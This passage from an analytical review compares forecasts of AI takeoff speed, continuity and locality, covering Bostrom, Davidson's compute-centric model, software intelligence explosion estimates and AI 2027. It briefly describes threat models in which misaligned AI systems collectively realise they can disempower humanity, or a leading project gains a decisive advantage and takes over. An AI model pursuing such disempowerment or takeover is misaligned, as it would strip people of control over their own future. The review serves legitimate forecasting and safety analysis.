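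The argument also assumes that each project improves mainly through its own work, which was one of Yudkowsky's conditions for a local explosion. Bostrom himself says that the speed of takeoff is a separate question from how much of the world economy takes part in it.

Even a single project might not put a small group in control. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the US government controlled it and was ultimately accountable to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. Bostrom thinks governments would probably try to nationalise an AI project if they realised it was close to takeoff.

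### Whether the thresholds matter

Rob Bensinger objected in 2018 that neither the start nor the endpoint of Bostrom's takeoff is strategically important. He called "human-level intelligence" a bad concept and strong superintelligence an arbitrary endpoint, since what matters is whether an AI can gain a decisive strategic advantage. He preferred more specific thresholds, such as whether an AI can match an average human engineer in at least one messy, real-world field.

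This is a good objection to using Bostrom's duration as a measure of warning time. An AI might be able to take over long before it exceeds humanity's combined intelligence, or might reach that level and still face equally capable rivals. But Bostrom's thresholds have the advantage of describing only ability, so regulation or slow adoption can't delay his end point as they could delay a rise in world output. He treats whether the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage as a separate question, so it's possible to examine how the answer depends on speed. His starting point is harder to defend, given Baumann's point that machines have different strengths from people. Bostrom accepts in an endnote that a system may pass his baselines gradually.

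*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports a different objection, that we should measure takeoff by the work needed to make AI systems safe instead of by calendar time. Six months might be plenty if the remaining safety work takes two months, but far too little if it takes ten years. This approach would be more useful for judging the danger, but nobody can measure the remaining work well.

### What Bostrom wrote in 2026

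In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence, given that delay allows more safety research but also means more people die of disease and ageing in the meantime. He models the launch as a single event for simplicity, but adds in a footnote that superintelligence may instead arrive through a "more continuous and distributed process" of advances, deployments and integration into the economy.

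In the footnote, Bostrom gives more weight to gradual and widely shared progress than he did in his 2014 diagram of one system's rising ability. He doesn't say there how long the process would take, so the footnote doesn't revise his earlier view on speed. For many of the cases he models, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Such a pause is possible only if people still control the system at that stage.

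### Bostrom's scores

| Entry | Bostrom's position |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Intellectual capability of the most advanced AI system |
| Start and end points | From an adult human's ability to far beyond humanity's combined ability, both as of 2014 |
| Clock | Calendar time |
| Continuity | No figure stated; mostly smooth curves, with a leap past human level possible |
| Speed | Minutes to years more likely than decades or centuries |
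| Locality | One project outweighs the rest if takeoff is fast; either outcome if moderate; several projects probably take off together if slow |

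## Compute-based models from Davidson to 2026

In Bostrom's equation, progress depends on effort and difficulty, but he doesn't measure either. Later modellers estimate both from data on chips, algorithms and research spending. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson simulates how these inputs would drive one another and gets a median takeoff of about three years.

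### Where Davidson starts and stops the clock

Takeoff in this model starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely or does with the brain, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably switch to AI within a year if they made it a priority, and that there are enough computers to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

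World output was about $100 trillion a year and workers received roughly half of it, so AI that could do 20% of their tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year. In 2023 Davidson judged that AI could readily automate less than 1% of those tasks. He calls the 20% figure fairly arbitrary, though a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by the time AI could do 50%, it might already have transformed the world.

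Davidson's forum post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* separately estimates how quickly people will use AI. If AI does what people intend, he expects about ten years between its deployment in 20% of tasks and in more than 95%, compared with about three years for capability. If it doesn't, its impact could come much more suddenly, when AI systems collectively realise that they can disempower humanity. He gives about a 15% chance that AI will reach that point while adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy.

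### The loop

Davidson measures AI development in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The simulation repeats these steps:

1. A developer trains the largest model it can. Its effective compute equals the money spent, times the computing power each dollar buys, times the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of tasks. In Davidson's best guess, 10³² arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms would be enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them.
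3. AI takes over those tasks in the general economy and in research on chips and algorithms. World output grows faster, and so does research.
4. Once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential and raise their spending more quickly.
5. More money, better chips and better algorithms make the next training run larger.

The distance from 10³² to 10³⁶ is four factors of ten. Davidson considers anything from one to eight plausible, and bases his guess on several kinds of weak evidence:

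| Evidence | Reasoning | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and crossing the gap might need two more improvements that large | About 5 factors of ten |
| Human brains | A tenfold larger brain might add 120 IQ points, and a tenfold larger model might need 100 times the training compute | About 2 |
| Length of training tasks | The easiest 20% of tasks may need training on problems that take seconds, and the hardest on problems that take months | More than 5 |
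| Redesigning jobs | Automating part of a job may be almost as difficult as automating all of it | Smaller than otherwise |

The brain estimate extrapolates from a finding that a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, an extrapolation Davidson admits is heroic. The estimate also treats intelligence as a single scale. AI may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so it could do 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest.

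### From twelve years to three

Davidson first estimates how fast effective compute would grow without help from AI. Once investors recognize AI's potential, he expects worldwide spending on AI computing to double about every three years. The share of that computing used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a ceiling. Computing power per dollar initially doubles about every three years, and the efficiency of algorithms doubles every 2.2 years. Together, these trends raise effective compute by about 0.7 factors of ten a year at first and 0.4 later. At an average of 0.5, crossing four factors of ten takes eight years.

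He then adds more detail in stages:

| Version | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation without help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model without help from AI, including further delays | 12 years |
| Full model with AI doing some of the work | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

AI's help shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. To calculate this effect, suppose AI takes over a fraction *x* of tasks. People can move to the others, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *x*) times as much human work. If AI only matches people's output on its own tasks, total output rises by the same factor. AI may do much more than that because it is easy to copy, but the remaining human tasks still limit total output. With Davidson's best guess for how severe this bottleneck is, even unlimited AI labour could raise output by a factor of only 1/(1 − *x*)³.

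| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain in output | Largest gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The same formula applies to research. In the full model, machinery is a further limit because neither people nor AI can replace it. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing every cognitive task, with no extra machinery, would raise world output about sixfold and the pace of chip research about a hundredfold. Research on algorithms needs computers for experiments rather than machinery, and this need can limit it in a similar way.

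The median falls from five years to three partly because the simulations exclude combinations of inputs that would imply AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development. Excluding these lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. The simulations also allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already be able to do 40% of those in research.

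### What moves the result most

The most important input is how much effective compute it takes to train AGI, followed by the size of the gap. After these come how much researchers get in one another's way, and how quickly algorithms improve as people do more research. The table shows how the estimate changes if AGI needs much less compute, and how Davidson adjusts it for things the model leaves out. All the figures assume full automation before 2100:

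| Estimate | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, with a median of about 10³⁶ operations to train AGI | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| Simulations, with a median of about 10³¹ operations | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 6.1 years |
| Davidson's own view | 0.3 years | 3 years | 20 years |

If AGI needs only a thousand times as much effective compute as existing systems, the gap can't be larger than a factor of a thousand. Takeoff would also start while the largest training run still used a small part of the world's chips, so a developer could cross much of the gap by using more of them. Davidson finds it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years from the model unless AGI is extremely difficult to train.

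Davidson's own range for takeoff length is wider than that of the main simulations. He gives more weight to very short takeoffs because progress might jump, and to long ones because companies need time to gather data, deploy AI and move people to new work.

In the model, if the difficulty of AGI stays the same, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by about three years, because AI starts to help with research later. This result also depends on the other inputs staying fixed. For example, if a shortage of training data made the last tasks hard to automate and also discouraged investors, AGI would probably arrive later even though takeoff would be slower.

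Davidson's results fall close to the boundary in Christiano's test for slow takeoff, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles over one year. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time in Davidson's simulations is 8.4 years. It falls to 2.4 years two years before full automation and 0.7 years one year before. Interpolating between these figures gives growth of about 1.8-fold in the four years before the first one-year doubling, slightly less than the test requires. This is only a rough check, because each median can come from a different simulation and the model leaves out delays in deploying AI. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expects a couple of doublings to take a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and later ones slightly more than half as long. He also gives more than a 20% chance that one will take less than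 an eighth as long as the one before.

### The software loop

Davidson's takeoff period ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. He expects AI to go from AGI to superintelligence in less than a year, mainly because AI could do so much research on algorithms. The first doubling of software efficiency after AGI might take a month or less. Whether later doublings get faster or slower depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

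Let *S* be software efficiency and *E* the total research effort so far, both measured relative to their starting levels. By the definition of *r*:

*S* = *E*^*r*, so *E* = *S*^(1/*r*)

Doubling *S* therefore requires multiplying total effort by 2^(1/*r*), and each successive doubling requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the last. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. If twice as many researchers also do twice as much useful work in a month, then each doubling takes this many times as long as the last:

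2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1, the extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, and growth is exponential. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | Time for all later doublings to finish |
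|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | About 1,500 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 85 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 10 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |

The last column is only a mathematical limit, but the ten-doubling column shows real effects of *r*. Davidson's 2023 model put *r* at about 1.25. A later estimate by Davidson and Houlden is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. A thousandfold gain would take eleven weeks at the top of that range and fifteen centuries at the bottom.

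Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Davidson, uses the same threshold but measures *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic progress by the growth rate of the number of researchers. For example, rates of 25% and 20% a year give an *r* of 1.25. Eth and Davidson find that software has probably been improving faster than the research workforce has been growing, so they think the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

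The right adjustment for duplicated work depends on whether *r* is measured from useful work or from the number of researchers. Twice as many researchers may do less than twice as much useful work, because they repeat one another's experiments or wait for one another's results. Suppose that doubling the workforce multiplies useful work by 2^*p*, with *p* below 1. If *r* counts useful work, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − *p*) times as long as the last. At *r* = 2 and *p* = 0.5, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential and there is no explosion. If *r* comes from the growth in researchers, it already includes the loss from duplication. The threshold for an explosion then stays at 1, and each doubling takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last. With the same values, that is 0.84 times, so growth is explosive. Two modellers who both report *r* = 2 can therefore disagree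 about whether software would explode.

### Three explosions and who controls them

Even if software alone can't sustain accelerating progress, AI could still improve itself through hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops. AI can write better software, design better chips, or build more chips with the help of robots. They expect AI to automate these in that order, because software work is entirely virtual and chip production requires advanced robots. Each new loop would add to the earlier ones, giving three possible explosions:

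| | Software | AI technology | Full stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI has taken over | AI research | AI research and chip research | Both, plus building and running chip factories |
| Slowest step | Training a model, about three months | Installing new technology and making enough new chips, many months | Building factories, years |
| Chance that progress accelerates | About 50% | About 75% | About 90% |
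| Possible growth in effective compute | About 12 factors of ten | About 18 | About 23, or 32 using all the sun's energy |
| Who holds power | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | The same owners, with indirect influence for chip suppliers | Owners of AI, chips and much of heavy industry |
| Countries most likely to take part | United States | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | These and others, including China and the Gulf states |

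The probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the overall chances are lower. Recently, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced an improvement about as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude would bring four more improvements of that size.

A software explosion large enough to put the leader very far ahead could give control to one country or even one company. A full-stack explosion would need mines, power stations, factories and robots, which no single AI company owns. Locality therefore depends partly on whether *r* is above 1. If software progress soon slows, the leader needs factories owned by others to keep advancing.

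Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. In the gradual one, AI progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and accelerates only once AI can help build factories. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, then more slowly until hardware catches up. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds faster ways to make chips. The bumpy scenario is especially hard to describe as "fast" or "slow", since years of industrial expansion might separate the sudden software improvement from the most powerful AI.

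In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten years. They illustrate a millionfold gain as going from 30,000 AI researchers, as good as top human experts and each thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

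### AI 2027, the AI Futures Model and GATE

The forecast that accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, starts takeoff at a much more specific point, the "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. Takeoff ends with AI that is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. The forecast's median estimate of the time between the two is about a year.

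The forecasters estimated how long people would need to make each improvement without AI's help, then divided by how much they thought AI would speed up the work. They assumed that a superhuman coder would make AI research five times as fast as with people alone, and that this would rise to 25 times once AI could do all the research as well as the best people. Their takeoff is faster than Davidson's partly because they measure from a later point, when AI can do all the coding. Davidson's takeoff could already have been under way for years by then. The short duration also depends on the assumed speed-ups, which are judgments about systems that don't exist yet.

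The AI Futures Model, which the same group released in December 2025, combines forecasts of when AI will automate coding and what happens next. It treats coding separately from "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The distinction is useful because an AI could write many experiments quickly without knowing which were worth running. Takeoff starts when coding is automated and again ends at superintelligence. Its length depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves as AI gets more effective compute.

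GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, treats investment differently from Davidson's model. Davidson assumes that spending starts to rise faster once AI reaches a certain level, an assumption he calls "hacky". In GATE, a planner divides spending among chips, AI research and everything else to make people as well off as possible over time. Investment can therefore rise before AI has automated much, because the planner foresees the benefits. Real investors may be less patient and less certain than this planner. GATE's main output is a path for investment, automation and economic growth up to full automation, so the length of takeoff depends on which points on the path one chooses as its start and end.

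### Limits on computing power

A common objection to a software explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as researchers. If the number of chips is fixed, a hundred times as many AI researchers might only wait longer for the same computers. Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need, so the same chips could run more of them.

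This reply works best if small experiments are good guides to how large models will behave. Suppose a company can afford ten full-sized training runs a year. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it could do twenty runs of the old size. But if it can learn what it needs only by testing models as advanced as its newest one, it may use the whole gain to train more advanced models and still get only ten results a year.

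Past data can't easily settle this, because the number of researchers and the computing power available to them grew together. Some of the progress behind a measured *r* above 1 may have come from additional chips rather than from researchers. Davidson and Houlden intend their figure of 1.2 to cover cognitive work alone, but they had to use judgment to separate its effect from that of computing power.

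Training time is another obstacle. In the table above, the tenth doubling at *r* = 2 takes a little over a day, whereas training a leading model takes about three months. Eth and Davidson answer that more efficient algorithms could also shorten training runs, and that developers can improve a model after training without retraining it from scratch. The second method is quick, but Davidson and colleagues expect it to eventually give diminishing returns.

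*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that, with these delays, growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to go once around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. This makes such growth harder to achieve than the economic models suggest. Progress could still be faster than exponential even if every round took the same time. For example, if each round took three months and successive rounds multiplied capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, capability would be 1,024 times as high after a year.

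Davidson and colleagues consider a takeoff of minutes, hours or days very unlikely because training takes time and computing power is limited. They say that even very aggressive inputs to Davidson's model produce a takeoff lasting months. This is good evidence against Bostrom's "fast" category if AI continues to depend on large training runs. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who thinks someone might find a method that doesn't need them.

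### Tasks that resist automation

A few tasks that AI can't do may hold back all the others. If AI does 90% of research but every project still needs people for the remaining 10%, research might become only ten times as fast, however many AI systems there are. With Davidson's best guess for the bottleneck, unlimited AI labour could make research a thousand times as fast. He bases that guess on evidence from the ordinary economy that he calls only weakly relevant.

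Davidson used to think the last 10% of tasks would be a serious obstacle. He now thinks AI able to do the other 90% would speed up research and attract so much investment that it wouldn't take long to automate the rest. This argument is good if the remaining tasks only need more effective compute, but weaker if they need data that people can collect only slowly, such as the results of year-long business decisions. His model leaves out data, and he accepts that including it could make takeoff slower or faster.

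AI also doesn't have to automate every job before it can automate its own development. Laws might require a human doctor or judge for decades without slowing a company that uses AI to write algorithms. This favours the forecasts that start with AI research, but it also means we may learn little about the wider economy from the length of their takeoff.

### What the models assume and what they find

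Davidson assumes that capability improves continuously as effective compute rises, so a smooth curve from his simulations is not evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Outside the model, he gives about a 6% chance that AI near human level will advance in a single jump by more than ten years of progress at the past rate. The later models also use smooth relationships between research, computing and capability, even when their authors expect dramatic results.

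Davidson puts about 15% on a takeoff of less than a year without any discontinuity beyond a small gap. He agrees with Christiano that takeoff is probably continuous, but the model shows that it could still leave people little time. This finding is more informative than the smoothness of the curve because it follows from estimates of spending and research returns that people can check separately.

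The compute-based models mostly leave out locality. Davidson models the world's largest training run and doesn't say which company owns it, who copies its methods or whether a rival is close behind. A few years after investors recognize AI's economic potential, that run uses about 10% of the world's AI computing, but this isn't the leader's share of capability. Davidson argues separately that a faster takeoff gives advances less time to spread, which would leave fewer important developers. *AI 2027* describes one American company leading and China stealing a copy of its model, but these events come from the story, not the growth equations.

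### The models' scores

Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance that a software explosion will compress at least ten years of AI progress into one. Exactly ten years of progress in one year would put AI nine years ahead of its old trend. This is a rough measure of continuity, and it falls just below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. Someone who already expected progress to accelerate would measure a smaller jump.

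| Entry | Davidson (2023) | Software explosion (Forethought, 2025) | *AI 2027* takeoff forecast (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Capability, with enough computers to use it | Software efficiency and capability | Capability |
| Start and end points | AI could readily automate 20%, then 100%, of cognitive tasks by 2020 value | From full automation of AI research until software progress slows | From a superhuman coder to superintelligence |
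| Clock | Calendar time | Calendar time | Calendar time |
| Continuity | Smooth by assumption; about 6% on a jump of over ten years outside the model | Smooth by assumption; about 20% on more than ten years of progress in under one | Smooth by assumption; no figure stated |
| Speed | Median about 3 years | About 60% on more than three years of progress in under one | Median about 1 year |
| Locality | Not modelled | Potentially one company; wider if progress also needs chip suppliers and factories | One company leads, as part of the scenario |

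## The views side by side

The table below compares the five views on the same three axes and adds three more views: Eric Drexler's AI services, Daniel Kokotajlo's smooth takeoff with a single winner, and the sceptics' view that growth will not surge. Each entry starts with the quantity it measures. Plain text shows what the author states, and italics mark inferences from the author's other claims.

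| View | Continuity | Speed | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Design: close precursors exist. Effect on the world: *large jump* | Capability: seconds to years from sustained self-improvement to superintelligence (2013) | Power to act: one project outweighs the rest, as the likelier outcome |
| Hanson | Innovation: mostly small advances. World output: *moderate to large jump* | World output: about a decade of transition, then doublings every few weeks or months | World output: spread across the economy |
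| Christiano | World output: growth passes through the intermediate rates, *so no substantial jump on an accelerating trend* | World output: a few years, with doublings getting shorter | Capability: rivals stay close behind the leader |
| Bostrom | Capability: *mostly smooth*, with a leap possible | Capability: minutes to years more likely than decades or centuries | Capability: one leader if takeoff is fast, several if slow |
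| Davidson, for the compute-based models | Capability: smooth by assumption; about 6% on a jump of over ten years outside the model | Tasks AI could readily automate: about three years from 20% to 100% | Capability: not modelled; fewer contenders if takeoff is faster |
| Drexler | Power to act: potentially decisive AI comes before high-level AI, *so no large jump* | Not stated | Capability: many specialised systems, *with no project far ahead* |
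| Kokotajlo | Capability: *no large jump* | World output: about 85% on a takeoff too fast for Christiano's test (2021) | Power to act: one project can win |
| Sceptics | World output: *no jump* | World output: no surge, with doublings still taking years or longer | Capability: *spread across many projects* |

Entries in the same column often measure different things, so they can differ without conflicting. Davidson's three years and Hanson's decade could both be right if AI learned to do every cognitive task in three years and the economy took ten to reorganise around it.

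Drexler expects separate systems to do individual tasks well before any one system can do all of them. AI research is one of those tasks, so he treats self-improvement as a matter of degree. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes a range from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself. In a comment quoted in Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, Drexler finds it extremely implausible that humanity will face high-level AI before some well-resourced group has AI that could already be decisive. If anything like a fast takeoff happens, he expects it in a world "already far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory". This puts him close to Christiano on what comes first, but doesn't settle how long the last stage will take. His score on locality is also less certain than it looks, because one company could own most of the specialised systems.

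Davidson's model fits Drexler's picture quite well. The *Takeoff speeds report* counts a collection of systems as AGI if together they can do nearly every cognitive task. But Davidson personally expects a single system that exceeds people at nearly all of those tasks to follow very soon after. If so, AI services would be only a brief stage.

Kokotajlo describes a takeoff in which AI progress accelerates without a jump, but the leading companies stop publishing their research and keep using everyone else's. Spying and leaks cut the leader's advantage from a year to six months. By then, six months brings as much progress as decades did during the industrial revolution, so the leader may be able to take over. He claims that this outcome is reasonably likely, not that it is the most likely one.

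The sceptics' row covers people who doubt that economic growth will become very high, though some of them may still expect superintelligent computers. Barnett mentions a post by the Effective Altruism Foundation suggesting that growth may already have peaked, because it has slowed since the 1960s despite personal computers and the internet. In 2020 he named the philosopher William MacAskill as a notable sceptic, but MacAskill is now a poor example because he co-wrote the 2025 paper that estimates about a 50% chance that software progress will accelerate once AI does the research. A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a post about Eli Dourado's doubts over AI's economic impact, points out that such doubts don't bear on how fast AI capabilities will improve. Someone could therefore share the sceptics' forecast for world output and still expect a sudden takeover, which is roughly what Yudkowsky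 expected in 2021.

### Two earlier tables

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which maps how disputed assumptions about AI lead to different outcomes, scored three authors and a generic sceptic in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*. Issa Rice scored five views on a personal wiki, in Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*. The table gives the project's answer first and Rice's second, with a dash where there is none:

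| View | Intelligence explosion? | Discontinuity? | Concentrated in one or a few projects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| Christiano | Yes / Yes | No / No | No / No |
| Hanson | No / No? | No / No | No / No |
| Kokotajlo | – / Yes | – / No | – / Yes |
| Drexler | – / No? | – / No | – / No? |
| Sceptics | No / – | No / – | No / – |

Both tables list Hanson as not expecting an intelligence explosion, although Rice isn't sure. The project defines an explosion as AI speeding up AI progress until the rate of progress is nearly vertical over a large range. An economy that keeps doubling every month doesn't meet that definition. The tables' answer therefore fits Hanson's preferred model, but not the version in which producers learn by doing and growth can keep accelerating.

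Hanson is a "no" on discontinuity in both tables but has a moderate to large jump in the full table above, because the project counts only a jump in AI capability around human level as a discontinuity and records a new growth mode under speed. Its entry for his speed, a doubling time of weeks to months, describes the economy once human-level AI has matured and leaves out the decade he expects the transition to take.

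The project's "yes" for Yudkowsky relies on treating intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly one quantity, but the differences between them matter a lot in his dispute with Christiano. A comment below the post gives an example. Suppose ten times as much computing power raises a language model's accuracy on some test from 99% to 99.9%, exactly on trend. The larger model might be able to plan a year ahead instead of a day, and so run a company, when the smaller one could do little more than write news articles. Usefulness would have jumped even though accuracy stayed on trend. Yudkowsky expects something like this, so the full table scores design and effect separately.

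Christiano's score for locality depends on where one draws the line between distributed and concentrated AI. The project counts AI as distributed if many systems have comparable power, and as concentrated if a few projects lead. It puts Christiano under "distributed", but he expects the best systems to come from large laboratories. If only three laboratories led, with similarly powerful systems, the project's definition would count AI as concentrated, even though none of the three could dominate the others.

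Rice's table has a different problem. It merges continuity with locality by defining a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined. If someone published a method that advanced every project by thirty years overnight, Rice's definition wouldn't count it as a discontinuity, though it would be a moderate jump by AI Impacts' measure. Now suppose one project's capability has doubled every week for years and keeps doing so until it passes everyone else combined. Rice's definition could count that as a discontinuity if a few weeks is sudden enough, but AI Impacts' measure wouldn't.

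The merged definition also makes Kokotajlo's position look stranger than it is. According to a note on Issawiki, a decisive strategic advantage without a discontinuity is "a little weird", because a project with that advantage could probably produce a discontinuity soon afterwards. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that the project needed a discontinuity to gain the advantage. Kokotajlo also has several scenarios in mind, according to the same page, so his single row simplifies his view.

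Rice asks whether the world changes significantly before AI reaches the critical threshold, a useful question that the project has no column for. The answer is "no" only in Yudkowsky's row.

### What the main disagreements are about

Yudkowsky and Hanson both expect growth far faster than any in history, but disagree about how fast one AI system would grow compared with everyone else. Suppose a project starts with 1% of world output and doubles every four weeks. If everyone else doubles every fifteen years, the project passes half of world output in about six months. If everyone else doubles every five weeks, it takes two and a half years, and if they also double every four weeks, its share stays at 1%. Hanson also thinks machine intelligence has no special date of invention, which leaves no obvious moment when one project could start growing faster than the rest.

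Yudkowsky and Christiano agree much more than their long argument suggests. Christiano says he accepts the central thesis of Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) and most of its arguments. On Issawiki, Rice wonders whether they disagree at all, since Yudkowsky seems to write only about the speed of takeoff, not the years before it. That is a reasonable reading of the 2013 report, but in 2021 Yudkowsky predicted nearly normal economic growth until takeoff, while Christiano expects weaker AI to have transformed the economy by then.

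Part of their disagreement is over how many breakthroughs remain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* offers rough bands:

| Breakthroughs still needed | New paradigms | Smaller breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 0 to 2 | 0 to 9 |
| Intermediate | 3 to 9 | 10 to 100 |
| Huge number | More than 10 | More than 100 |

For comparison, the project counts about three paradigms in AI so far and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. It assumes for simplicity that the remaining ones are about equal in size. The last one then covers a third of the distance to human-level AI if three remain, which fits Yudkowsky's view, and 2% if fifty remain, which fits Christiano's. But the "few" band includes zero, meaning that existing methods would be enough with more computing power. In that case, the question is whether an AI with slightly too little computing power is almost as useful as one with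 enough, which can't be answered by counting breakthroughs.

Hanson and Christiano share a label mainly for historical reasons. Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that "the gradualist torch has passed" from Hanson to Christiano. Their predictions differ over what happens once growth is fast, though Rice asks on Issawiki whether they differ at all or whether Hanson's scenario just has extra parts. Suppose the economy has just doubled in one month. On Hanson's view, the next doubling also takes about a month, and the economy grows roughly 4,000-fold over the following year. On Christiano's view, the next doubling takes perhaps two weeks and the one after that a week, until something physical stops the acceleration.

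The difference between Hanson's and Christiano's views would be hard to see in advance, because growth accelerates during the transition on both. It is also smaller than it appears. Hanson said in 2023 that an even faster growth mode might follow within a year or two, and a series of steps spaced that closely would look much like Christiano's curve.

### One author's test applied to another

Christiano has called Hanson a central example of someone who expects a slow takeoff. But a sudden switch from fifteen-year to one-month doublings of output fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which requires output to double over four years before the first one-year doubling starts. The first one-year doubling would end about four weeks after the switch, and output would have grown by only 20% in the four years before that doubling started.

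A gradual switch can pass. Let *g* be the growth rate at some moment, counted in doublings a year, and suppose it rises by the same factor *m* every year. The number of doublings in the next year is:

*g*(*m* − 1) / ln *m*

The number in the previous four years is:

*g*(1 − *m*⁻⁴) / ln *m*

The first one-year doubling starts when the first expression equals 1. Takeoff is slow if the second is at least 1 at that moment, so:

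1 − *m*⁻⁴ ≥ *m* − 1, which means *m* + *m*⁻⁴ ≤ 2

This holds for values of *m* from 1 up to about 1.93. In other words, the growth rate can almost double every year and takeoff will still count as slow. Going from fifteen-year to one-month doublings multiplies the growth rate by 180, which takes nearly eight years at that pace. The table shows what happens when the same switch takes more or less time:

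| Length of the switch | Yearly rise in the growth rate | Growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Christiano's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.20-fold | Fast |
| 2 years | 13-fold | 1.22-fold | Fast |
| 5 years | 2.8-fold | 1.53-fold | Fast |
| 8 years | 1.91-fold | 2.02-fold | Slow |
| 10 years | 1.68-fold | 2.44-fold | Slow |

So the decade-long transition that Hanson forecast in 2023 passes, provided the acceleration is spread evenly over the decade, but his formula for combining an old economy with a new one doesn't spread it evenly. If the next transition is as gradual as the industrial revolution (*a* = 0.094), a switch to one-month doublings barely passes, with 2.1-fold growth in the preceding four years, and a switch to 2.3-week doublings fails, with about 1.5-fold growth. If the transition is as sharp as the one to farming, both switches fail by a wide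 margin. Christiano's description of Hanson is therefore fair if industry is the right precedent and the new mode isn't too fast.

The *Takeoff speeds report* simplifies Christiano's test to the ratio between one doubling time and the next. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and one of 2 or less slow. Hanson's sudden switch has a ratio of 180. The largest ratio in Davidson's list of past doublings, which starts in 5000 BC, is 2.7. Hanson calculates that industry speeds up growth 144-fold compared with farming, but the industrial revolution was gradual enough to spread that speed-up over many doublings. AI Impacts did find a plausible ratio above 4 around the start of farming, so farming is again the precedent that matters for Hanson.

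The takeoff Davidson expects has the same shape as Christiano's, but its median doubling times narrowly fail the test, as calculated earlier. The ratios of 3 or 4 that he expects are at or just below his threshold for "fast", though he also finds it plausible that every ratio will be below 2. Slow adoption could still let output pass the test, for example if businesses took ten years to use what AI had learned to do in three.

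Bostrom's categories do little to separate these authors. Davidson's three years from 20% to 100% of tasks is "moderate", Bostrom's word for a takeoff lasting months or years. Davidson's view is also moderate by Bostrom's own start and end points, because he expects AI to go from human level to superintelligence within a year, though not within days. Christiano's few years are moderate too. Hanson's decade is on the border between moderate and slow if the categories are applied to output, and Yudkowsky's range of seconds to years covers both fast and moderate.

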